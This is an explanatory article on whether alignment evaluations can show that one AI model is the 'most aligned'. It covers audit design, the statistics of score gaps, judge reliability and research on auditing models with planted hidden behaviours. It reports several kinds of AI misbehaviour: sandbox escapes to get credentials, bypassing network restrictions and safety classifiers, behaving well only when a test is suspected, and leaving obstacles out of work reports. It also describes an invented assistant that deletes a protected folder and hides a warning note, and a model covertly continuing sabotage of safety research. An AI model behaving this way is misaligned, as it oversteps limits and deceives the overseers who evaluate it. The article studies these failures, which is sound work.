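# Can alignment test scores show that one AI model is the "most aligned"?

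## What do developers claim when they call a model their "most aligned"?

Companies that build large AI models test each new one before release, and the bigger companies usually publish the results in a report called a system card. Some of the tests concern alignment, which is roughly whether the model does what its developer and users want and stays within the limits they set. Developers compare the results with those of earlier models and sometimes conclude that the newest model is the best-aligned they have made.

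Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, makes one of the boldest versions of the claim. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had decided against a general release because the model was so good at breaking into software, and gave it to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The company still described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained "by essentially all available measures". It also warned that the model's rare misaligned actions could be "very concerning", and a few pages later rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, "but higher than for previous models".

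How can the best-aligned model bring more risk from misalignment? There is no contradiction here, but seeing why takes a few distinctions.

### Behaviour, goals, ability and risk

A system card covers much more than alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has more than 190 pages, with chapters on weapons-related knowledge, hacking, harmful requests, coding ability and the model's apparent welfare. Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, which assess the danger from all its current models together. Anthropic mostly compares one model with the next in the system cards.

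"Aligned" itself has two meanings that are easy to run together. Suppose a tester asks a coding model to repair a faulty program, and the quickest way to make the fault disappear is to tamper with the checks that would reveal it. A model that repairs the program has behaved well. That is alignment as tested behaviour, and anyone can read it off the transcript. But one model might do the repair because it is aiming at a working program, and another because the job looks like a test and it expects a grade. The two transcripts could match word for word. The models would part ways only later, on a job where nobody seemed to be checking. Alignment in this second sense is about the goals behind the behaviour. (Talk of goals need not imply that the model is conscious. It can simply mean whatever inside the model settles how it acts in situations that nobody has tried yet.)

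Testers also distinguish a model's propensity from its capability. Propensity is how readily the model does something, such as deleting a colleague's files when that would speed up its task. Capability is whether it can do something, such as get around the permission settings that protect those files. Risk is the harm to expect once people use the model. It depends on propensity and capability, and also on how many people use the model and what they let it access.

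A model that misbehaves less often can still do more expected damage. In a hypothetical example, model A does something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000, and the damage averages $100. Model B does so in only 1 task out of 5,000, but it is more able and people trust it with more, so the damage averages $1,000. B misbehaves a fifth as often, but its expected damage is 20 cents per task, compared with 10 cents for A. Anthropic similarly said that Mythos Preview's bad actions were rarer but that the model's skill made each one more worrying.

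The last term, validity, comes from educational and psychological testing. It means how well the evidence supports a particular use of a score, so the same score can be more valid for one use than for another. Passing a driving test is decent evidence that someone can handle traffic with an examiner in the next seat, but weaker evidence of how they drive alone at two in the morning, even if nothing is wrong with the test. Likewise, we can't judge whether an alignment score is good until we know what someone wants to conclude from it.

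### Four things the phrase can mean

At its most modest, the claim means that the model did better than its predecessors on a particular set of tests. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". In such an audit, one AI model puts another through invented situations, and a judge model grades the transcripts. For the claim to be true, the gap in scores only has to be bigger than chance would produce. But Anthropic's summary lists Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 as the models that Opus 5 surpassed, and omits Mythos Preview, although "to date" covers it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published about six weeks earlier, had ranked Mythos Preview slightly ahead of Mythos 5.

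Most readers will take the claim more broadly, to mean that the model behaves better in general, in everyday work as well as in tests. OpenAI came close to saying this about GPT-6 Astra in September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) called the model "a significant step forward in model alignment". Part of OpenAI's evidence was a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Such tasks are probably a better guide to ordinary conduct than invented emergencies, but they are OpenAI's own, and a customer's may be quite different. The number of flags also depends on what the flagging system can catch, and OpenAI reported in the same document that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

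A model that scores better on an audit may not behave better in use. Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on the audit, but when Anthropic monitored internal use, it found that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, about as often as Mythos 5 did. Opus 5 did this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. A real difference would be hard to see at rates that low, so I would not count this result against the audit, but it doesn't confirm the audit either.

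A claim about a model's goals is even harder to support. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it called the model its most aligned yet. But Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble* that Anthropic had also found that Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of the alignment tests as tests, and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Such a model may have good goals, or it may be behaving well because it recognises the test, and its score would be the same in either case. OpenAI likewise acknowledged in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, limits what the results reveal about its behaviour in new situations.

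Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model, without anyone knowing, is very unlikely. The alignment assessment is one of four grounds for that conclusion. The others are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed adversarially, and an analysis of the particular training that produced the current models. Anthropic's formal reasoning therefore does not infer a model's goals directly from its test scores, which would make a much weaker case on their own.

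"Most aligned" can also sound like "safest to release", but a model's safety depends partly on things that no alignment test measures. The Risk Report argues separately that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June as two configurations of one underlying model. Fable went to the general public with extra barriers against hacking and dangerous biology, and Mythos went to a few vetted partners with the relevant barriers lifted. Both products share whatever goals the model has, but how much harm each could do depends on its barriers and its customers.

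### The record since 2025

Developers do not call every new model their most aligned. Anthropic used that description for Sonnet 4.5 and, two months later, for Opus 4.5, though Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic added the words "with many subtleties". But Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 misbehaved at a rate comparable to its predecessor's, and Mythos 5 came out slightly behind Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, fell short of its recent Opus and Mythos models, and in September it described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression from Opus 5 on the audit. Similarly, the first of OpenAI's six headline findings about GPT-5.6 was that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

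Developers sometimes withhold the title "most aligned", so I think it carries some information when they use it, which counts in their favour. But the claim also depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the GPT-5.6 family had done worse than GPT-5.5 on at least one measure, so some of Astra's improvement may only reverse that decline. OpenAI also claimed, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported, that Astra is its most intelligent and aligned system to date. That broader claim requires Astra to be more aligned than GPT-5.5 too.

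Anthropic's launch post for Opus 5.5, also in September, made a claim about particular kinds of conduct. Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* quotes the company's statement that the model is "much less likely than recent models" to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep the boundaries it has been given. That claim covers what the model does on its own initiative, not how it responds to people with bad intentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in coding and computer-use tests, with the usual production safeguards off, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. Whether that makes Opus 5.5 less aligned depends on whether "aligned" includes refusing such requests, and Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 did count cooperation with misuse.

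Anthropic made a milder claim for its November releases, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the company said they did as well as or better than its recent models on most alignment measures, so they may have done worse on some.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios. Most could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5, the oldest model compared, tried to get credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 21%. The three newest models did so in 5.1% (Sonnet 5.5), 3.3% (Opus 5.5) and 3.1% (Mythos 5.2). The fall from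 39% to 3.1% within five months is large, but Mythos 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 comes to about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too small to support a ranking. Anthropic also cautioned that the 5.2 models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected a test, which makes their behavior outside tests harder to predict.

OpenAI claimed no overall advance in alignment for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol. According to the company's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, thinks the similar results are a bad sign. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and alignment itself to get harder, so unchanged scores would mean developers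 are falling behind. The scores alone can't show whether his forecast is right, but OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra gives it some support.

| Date | Model | Compared with | What the developer claimed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Earlier Claude models | Most aligned yet | Tangermann |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Frontier models | Most aligned to date | Mowshowitz |
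| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Comparable rate of misbehaviour | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | All models Anthropic had trained | Best-aligned by essentially all measures | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8; Mythos Preview | Roughly comparable; slightly behind | Anthropic |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6; recent Opus and Mythos models | Better on most measures; less aligned | Anthropic |
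| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.5 | More inclined to exceed the user's intent | OpenAI |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Earlier Claude models | Most aligned on the automated audit | Anthropic |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5; Mythos 5 | Slightly worse on the audit; better | Anthropic |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better aligned | OpenAI |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Recent Claude models | Much less likely to overstep or do what is hard to undo | Business Today |
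| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Recent Claude models | As good or better on most measures | Hindustan Times |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most evaluations | Mowshowitz |

### Our best, or the best by anyone?

Nearly every row of the table compares a model with its own developer's earlier models. Even if Opus 5 were the most aligned Claude model at its release and GPT-6 Astra the most aligned GPT model, that would not show which of the two behaves better.

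Anthropic has gone further at least twice, comparing its model with those of other developers. According to Mowshowitz, it called Opus 4.5 the most aligned *frontier* model, a term that includes other companies' most capable models. It also wrote that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Supporting such a claim requires running the same tests on the rival models. Anthropic's cards for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 each include a section of external comparisons using Petri, an audit tool that the company has published for others to run.

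Even when models take the same test, the result depends on whose idea of good behaviour it measures. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, and names adherence to it as a particular strength of Opus 5. A rival's model could do badly on that measure while faithfully following its own developer's rules. This hardly matters for lying to users or wrecking their files, which every developer disapproves of. It matters more for questions on which companies reasonably differ, such as when to refuse a request or how far to defer to the customer.

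Google is hard to place in any such ranking. In late 2025, Mowshowitz complained that Google gave only a brief overview of its Gemini 3 Pro tests and withheld many of the results. He found Anthropic withholding some results too. This is one reviewer's complaint about one model, and Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so it is weak evidence of what the company publishes now. Mowshowitz did accept Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.5, "especially for practical purposes right now". That qualifier is sensible because it covers how the model was behaving for people at the time, not its goals.

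## How is an alignment score produced, and how precise is it?

Anthropic based its July claim for Opus 5 on the automated behavioural audit. The Mythos Preview card described an earlier version of the audit in April, in enough detail to trace a score from the first written instruction to the published chart.

### From scenario to score

The audit starts with a list of about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten. Each scenario is an instruction to the investigator, the AI model that conducts the conversation. In some scenarios, a user wants help with something harmful. Others give the model under test a chance to misbehave unprompted, and the rest range from routine requests to odd situations that might bring out surprising behaviour. Anthropic limits how much of the list it publishes, because public scenarios could end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise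 the test.

The investigator improvises from there. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also write harmful replies in the tested model's name and see whether the model continues that behavior. If a conversation is unproductive, the investigator can rewind it or start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic added sessions on real but isolated computers. Some of these continue actual work sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved recklessly.

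Here is an invented example of a session, using only things the investigator can do. The scenario instructs the investigator to find out whether the model will destroy someone else's work to finish a job. The investigator casts the model as an assistant at a small shipping company and gives it tools for listing, compressing and deleting files. Then, playing a tired manager, it asks the model to free some disk space before a nightly job starts. The model asks for a list of files. The investigator makes one up, including an enormous folder that belongs to the accounts team and a note asking everyone to leave it alone until an inspection is over. When the model asks about the folder, the manager answers that there are ten minutes left and he doesn't care how it gets done. The model compresses the folder, deletes the original and reports that there is now plenty of space, without mentioning the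 note. The investigator then rewinds to the manager's answer and makes it milder to see what the model does without the pressure.

A judge model reads the session and scores it on several dozen dimensions. The Mythos Preview card lists 41, each scored on a scale that runs up to 10. They include faults such as reckless tool use, sycophancy, fraud and excessive refusal, and some good qualities, such as warmth, where a higher score is better. Our shipping assistant might get 6 for reckless tool use, 7 for failing to disclose its own bad behaviour and 1 for sycophancy.

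Anthropic ran every model through the whole list twice, once with each of two investigator models, for a total of about 2,300 sessions per model. One investigator was a version of Opus 4.6 with its guardrails reduced so that it would play a criminal. The other was Mythos Preview. Each investigator also graded the sessions it ran, so Mythos Preview tested and graded itself in half of its own audit.

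Anthropic had avoided this arrangement before because a model might judge its own work too generously. It changed course because Mythos Preview was far better than older models at eliciting bad behaviour in realistic situations. The company then compared the two investigators' results and found no sign of favouritism. There was no dimension on which one investigator showed Mythos Preview doing significantly worse than an older model while the other showed it doing significantly better. The check is useful but fairly lenient. Both investigators are Claude models, and a blind spot they share would not show up as a disagreement.

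### What "misaligned behaviour" averages

Each bar on the chart is a plain average. If s₁ is the judge's score for the first session on some dimension, s₂ its score for the second, and so on, then

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₃₀₀) ÷ 2,300

"Misaligned behaviour" is the dimension that matters most for headlines. Anthropic defines it as a catch-all for many forms of concerning behaviour in medium- and high-stakes scenarios, covering both help with human misuse and bad actions the model takes on its own initiative.

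For the catch-all, the judge makes a separate overall judgement of each session, and the bar is the average of those judgements. The judge might give our shipping assistant a 5 for misaligned behaviour alongside its 6, 7 and 1 on the other dimensions, but Anthropic publishes no weighted sum or other rule for getting from those three scores to the 5.

The score still depends on a weighting, though nobody wrote it down as numbers. Part of the weighting comes from the judge's instructions and how the judge applies them, which determine whether deleting a folder counts as worse than helping with a small fraud. The rest comes from the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model averages 3.0 on scenarios about misuse and 1.5 on everything else. Its overall score is 1.8 if misuse scenarios make up 20% of the list and 2.1 if they make up 40%, even though the model is the same.

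A model can also do worse on the catch-all but better on dimensions that most people would count as alignment. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on the catch-all, yet Anthropic found it less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, hallucinate its inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. An average of only those three dimensions would have ranked Mythos 5.1 ahead of Opus 5.

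OpenAI reports a separate result for each test in what its GPT-6 Astra card calls a "suite of alignment evaluations". According to Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, OpenAI's latest card, for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, separately covers topics including the gaming of oversight, misaligned behaviour found by the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body), and how hard the model is to monitor. OpenAI's overall conclusion, that little had changed on "most" of the evaluations, is a count of tests rather than an average of their results.

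OpenAI's practice lets readers see which behaviour changed. For instance, OpenAI made clear that its finding about GPT-5.6 overstepping came from separate tests on agentic coding tasks. But readers have to weight the evaluations themselves. A claim about "most" evaluations counts each one equally, and a test of minor overstatement surely shouldn't count as much as a test of sabotage.

### When is a gap bigger than chance?

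Anthropic shows a 95% confidence interval on each bar because a second audit of the same model would not give exactly the same score. The investigator would improvise differently, the model would answer differently, and another list of 1,150 scenarios would be easier or harder.

To compare two models, the best method is to pair them. Take each scenario in turn, subtract one model's score from the other's, and see how much these differences vary. The uncertainty of the average difference, called its standard error, is

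standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of scenarios)

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0 (an illustrative figure, not Anthropic's). With 1,150 scenarios, the standard error is 2.0 ÷ 33.9, or about 0.059. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 0.12. If the new model scores 0.1 better than the old one, the interval for the true gap runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.22, which includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. The new model may well be better, but a gap this size could also be due to chance.

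Because the two sessions on one scenario tend to have similar results, it is safer to average them first and divide by the square root of 1,150, the number of scenarios, than by the square root of 2,300, the number of sessions. A model that gives in to temptation in one session will probably do so again in the same scenario. Treating the sessions as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.042, which would overstate the audit's precision.

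Comparing error bars by eye can mislead because it ignores the pairing. Some scenarios are hard for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each scenario removes that shared difficulty. Suppose two models' own scores also have a standard deviation of 2.0, giving each average an interval of about ±0.12. If the averages were 0.15 apart, the intervals would overlap, and many readers would call the result a tie. But the paired interval for the gap runs from about 0.03 to 0.27, which excludes zero. Checking a close result therefore requires the score difference on each scenario, which a bar chart doesn't show.

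Repeating the audit makes the comparison more precise, but only up to a point. The difference between two models' scores varies across scenarios partly by chance, because the same model can handle the same scenario well once and badly the next time. It also varies because one model may be better with pushy managers and worse with forged documents. If each source contributes half of the variance in the example, ten runs of every scenario would reduce the standard error from 0.059 to 0.044, just enough to make a gap of 0.1 significant. Using ten times as many scenarios would cost about the same and reduce it to 0.019. Repetition works better for comparing the models only on these exact scenarios, because chance is then the only source of error, but hardly anyone cares about these scenarios for their own sake.

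Testing more dimensions also produces more false positives. If two models were equally good at everything and someone tested 41 dimensions at the 95% level, about two would show a "significant" difference by chance, and on average one of those would favour the new model. A standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each result when running more tests. With 41 dimensions, the strictest common correction raises the gap needed in our example from 0.12 to about 0.19.

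None of this weakens Anthropic's claim for Mythos Preview much. The company reported improvements on essentially all of its safety and alignment measures, many of them large, and chance doesn't produce that pattern. The 41 measures aren't independent, though, because the same judges scored them on the same sessions. Sampling error matters far more when the gap between models is small, such as Mythos 5.2's lead of 0.2 percentage points over Opus 5.5 in the sandbox test that Help Net Security described. If we treat the two results as separate samples of 1,800, the margin of error on that gap is about 1.2 points, six times the gap.

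A gap can also be statistically solid while its importance remains debatable. In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported how often models gave harmless answers to plainly harmful requests. Opus 4 did so 98.43% of the time (± 0.30), and the older Sonnet 3.7 did so 98.96% of the time (± 0.22). If those are 95% intervals, the gap of 0.53 points is larger than the combined margin of about 0.37, so it is probably real. Anthropic wrote that the models "performed similarly", which is a fair description of 98% and 99%, but Opus 4 gave harmful answers about one and a half times as often as Sonnet 3.7. With extra safeguards against biological misuse, the gap shrank to 0.20 points, well within the margin.

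The intervals account only for random variation. They are calculated as if the scenarios were a random sample from a larger set of situations, but people at Anthropic picked them. Anthropic noted that some scenarios continue real sessions in which particular older models had behaved badly, so a new model with equally bad habits in other situations would look better than it is. Extra runs would not reduce this kind of bias, though Anthropic thought the effect was small here and found that it made little difference which older model the sessions came from.

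### Behaviour too rare to show up

An average is also a poor way to detect rare disasters. If one session out of 2,300 went from a score of 1 to 10, the mean would rise by 0.004, which is a fifteenth of the standard error in the example above.

We could count disasters instead of averaging scores. If none occur in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the 95% confidence level. For 2,300 sessions, that is 0.13%, or roughly 1 session in 770. Because the audit's sessions come in pairs, they aren't fully independent, and the real limit is somewhat higher.

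| True rate per session | Events to expect in 2,300 sessions | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 23 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.23 | 79% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

Rates like those in the lower rows do occur. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes (1 in 2,000) and succeeded in about 0.01%. If the model made attempts at the same rate in the audit, there would be nearly a one in three chance that 2,300 sessions contained none. Anthropic found the behaviour because it reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts.

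An audit can partly make up for its small size by targeting specific behaviours. One of Anthropic's investigators asked Mythos Preview to find a way past the restrictions, and the model used the same technique that had appeared in training. This is a good way to learn what a model can and will do when instructed, but it gives much less evidence of how often the model would do it unasked. It also works only for behaviour that somebody has already thought of.

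Anthropic ran into this limit when it tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. It ran a scaled-up automated audit and roughly a dozen other checks, and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviour appeared later, in monitored internal use. Anthropic later said that many of the worst behaviours take a great many transcripts to find because they are rare, and that its automated auditor has trouble simulating very long tasks. The short deadline had also encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures.

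Internal monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour by earlier versions in less than 0.0002%. These rates can't be compared directly with the audit's 0.13%, which is a share of sessions. A completion is one response from the model, while a session is a long and deliberately provocative encounter that may contain dozens of conversations, each with many completions. The lower monitoring rates therefore don't show that the audit is far too coarse, or that the model behaves far better at work.

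The choice of unit can change how alarming a rate sounds. If a coding job took 200 completions and each had an independent 0.01% chance of an attempted bypass, about 2% of such jobs would contain at least one attempt. The real share would be lower if, as is probably the case, attempts cluster in jobs where something blocks the model. Customers can't use a rate per completion or per audit session to work out how many of their jobs will go wrong.

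Larger samples of ordinary tasks can measure rarer events. If OpenAI had seen no instance of some behaviour in its simulation of 54,000 Codex tasks, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 18,000 tasks, assuming the tasks were independent and the flagging system missed nothing. Ruling out a rate of 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) under the same assumptions would take about 1.5 million tasks.

### How reliable is the judge?

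So far we have assumed that the judge's scores are right. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *When No Benchmark Exists*, using a similar but smaller audit. In their tool, SimpleAudit, an investigator questions a model and a judge grades the conversation. The tool then converts the grades into a score from 0 to 100. They kept the same eight Norwegian scenarios throughout and tried different models as the investigator, the judge and the model being questioned, running every combination ten times.

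The first check was whether the tool could detect a difference that was certainly there. It compared ordinary models with altered copies that no longer refuse harmful requests. With reasonably capable judges and investigators, a run of the ordinary model outscored a run of its altered copy between 89% and 100% of the time. The scores therefore reflect a real difference, but removing refusals altogether is a crude change, and the gap between two neighbouring Claude models is probably much subtler.

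In the same study, the model under test explained the most variation in scores, at 0.52 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. The investigator came to 0.28 and the judge to 0.25. (The three figures needn't add up to 1.) A score therefore depends on the investigator and judge as well as the model, and changing either could move it noticeably.

Small AI judges can miss or underrate many serious failures. Gautam and colleagues took GPT-5 as their reference and counted how often a smaller judge passed, or rated as minor, a failure that GPT-5 had called critical or high in severity. A judge with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, did so 44% of the time. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion did so about 10% of the time. GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier verdicts in this way in 4% of cases, so even a good judge shouldn't be expected to score perfectly. The reference is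 also an AI model. If GPT-5 overlooks some kind of failure, this comparison won't show that a smaller judge overlooks it too. Gautam and colleagues name comparison with human judgement as a next step.

Disagreement between judges affects rankings less than it affects individual scores. The capable judges disagreed mostly about how harshly to score, and a harsh judge lowers every model's score, so much of the effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Errors don't cancel if the judge misses more of one model's failures than the other's. Suppose two models each commit 20 serious failures, and the judge misses 2 of the first model's and 8 of the second's because the second hides them better. The second model would then seem a third safer, with 12 recorded failures against 18.

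Investigators are a bigger problem. Gautam and colleagues found that a weak investigator applies too little pressure, while a very strong one drives even the ordinary models to such low scores that there is almost no gap between them. The best investigator for finding faults may therefore be a bad one for ranking models. This makes Anthropic's choice of Mythos Preview as an investigator look riskier, and the agreement between Anthropic's two investigators on the overall trends more valuable.

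The paper also concludes that scores settle down after ten runs, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. For an ordinary model, a single run of a scenario typically landed 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while an average of nine runs landed only 0.9 points from it. Because those nine runs are among the ten, their average is always exactly a ninth as far from the ten-run average as the omitted run is, however much scores vary between runs, and 0.9 is a ninth of 8.3. The average of a fresh set of ten runs would typically be about 3 points from the true long-run average.

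Most of the larger differences in the study remain despite this. But it suggests caution about results on individual scenarios in an audit like Anthropic's, where each model goes through each scenario only twice. One bad session is worth reading as an anecdote, but the average over 1,150 scenarios is much steadier because chance variation averages out.

Gautam and colleagues ran the same checks on Petri, Anthropic's public tool, and it passed them for a dimension called "concerning". But only about a third of Petri's 38 dimensions carried much information for comparing models, and those fell into a few clusters. The 41 dimensions in Anthropic's internal audit have not been through this analysis, but they probably also amount to far fewer than 41 separate measurements.

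### Can auditors find a fault that someone has planted?

The judge can only grade behavior that the investigator brings out. Researchers can test how well faults are brought out by training a model to have a secret fault and checking whether an automated auditor finds it.

In December 2025, Anthropic released a tool called Bloom and said it could reliably tell ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones, as reported in MPost's *Anthropic Introduces Bloom* (2025). This is much easier than finding an unknown fault, because the researcher names a behaviour at the start and Bloom generates scenarios designed to provoke it.

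In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the search harder. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviour by training each model on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

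The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and was told there was something to find. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. Using only an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used an auxiliary model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where success passed 80%. The gain was modest for models that had learned from demonstrations, and it largely disappeared after the tougher of the two kinds of training against confession. Some tools for examining the model's internals did worse than plain conversation. One of them, intended to push the model towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

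The result for Petri matters most here, since Anthropic's internal audit has a similar basic design. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of Petri sessions, its average success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but its results for some behaviors changed much more. With Petri, the agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without it, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to Petri's default scenarios, many of which concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. This suggests that what an audit finds depends on the scenarios it uses.

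These figures don't measure Anthropic's own detection rate. The company uses far more scenarios and much stronger investigators, and it reads what its models write during training. Its audit is also easier in one respect, because it measures how a model behaves and doesn't have to identify the cause. A model that flatters users can get a bad sycophancy score even if no one discovers that it was trained to do so. But the agent in *AuditBench* had ten guesses and a guarantee that there was something to find, and auditors of a real model have no such guarantee.

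Investigators may also not push hard enough. *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing AI agents that work through a computer's command line, argues that existing auditors asked to play a malicious user either refuse or fail to get the harmful result, which makes estimates of risk too optimistic. Anthropic deals with the refusals by reducing the investigator's guardrails. Failure to get the result is harder to fix. It is also harder to notice, because the session gets a low score for misaligned behaviour, just as it would if the model had behaved well.

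## Can one number rank models that have different faults?

Suppose one model flatters its users and another deletes files without asking. To say which is better aligned, someone has to decide how much flattery is as bad as a deleted file. Nobody has to make that decision if one model is at least as good as the other on every dimension and better on at least one. That model dominates the other, and no choice of weights can rank it lower.

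The arithmetic is short. When lower scores are better, the difference between the weighted averages of models A and B is

A − B = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + …

where the a's and b's are the two models' scores and the w's are the weights. If A dominates B, every bracket is zero or negative. Weights are never negative, so the total can't be positive. The best B can hope for is a tie, and only if all the weight falls on dimensions where the models are level.

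Dominance is hard to demonstrate even when it is real. If a new model is better on all 41 dimensions of an audit, and each measurement independently has a 95% chance of showing it, the chance that all 41 do is 0.95⁴¹, or about 12%. Testers therefore tend to require only that the new model not be significantly worse on any dimension. But a model can easily meet this standard in a small, noisy test, because such a test detects few significant differences of any kind. Researchers running drug trials use a better version, in which they state in advance how much worsening they would tolerate and then check that the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

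### How close did Mythos Preview come?

When Anthropic says "essentially all available measures", it is nearly claiming dominance. Besides the audit, Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview follows its constitution. An investigator model built situations around 40 parts of the constitution where the behaviour Anthropic wants differs from generic good behaviour. Opus 4.6 then graded about 1,000 conversations per model on 15 dimensions, from −3 to +3. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview beat three earlier Claude models on 8 of the 15 dimensions and was statistically level with the next-best model on the other 7.

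That meets the looser standard, although the 15 dimensions overlap. One covers the overall spirit of the constitution, four cover broad areas such as ethics, and ten cover specific traits such as honesty. A single lie could lower a model's score at all three levels, so eight wins provide less evidence than eight independent results would.

Scores are more convincing when they cover two faults and avoiding one tends to cause the other. A model can avoid destructive actions by giving up at the first difficulty, so Anthropic counted both failures in a set of simulated tasks. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%, the best result on both measures. Its cooperation with misuse was also less than half that of Opus 4.6, and its rate of needless refusals was no higher. A model that had only become more timid would have done less harm but given up and refused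 needlessly more often.

The clearest evidence against dominance comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes the method. UK AISI has one model write the beginning of an attempt to sabotage safety research, cuts the record off partway, and gives it to the model under test as that model's own earlier work. Ideally the model would notice the problem and report or fix it. According to Anthropic, an early snapshot of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6.

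UK AISI also checked whether the models concealed what they were doing. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning and visible output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for the two older models. Multiplying how often each model continued by how often its reasoning and output disagreed gives a covert sabotage rate of about 4.6% for Mythos Preview and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. This is a rough estimate, because the institute measured concealment on a subset of the cases. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, but by this estimate it did so covertly about thirty times as often.

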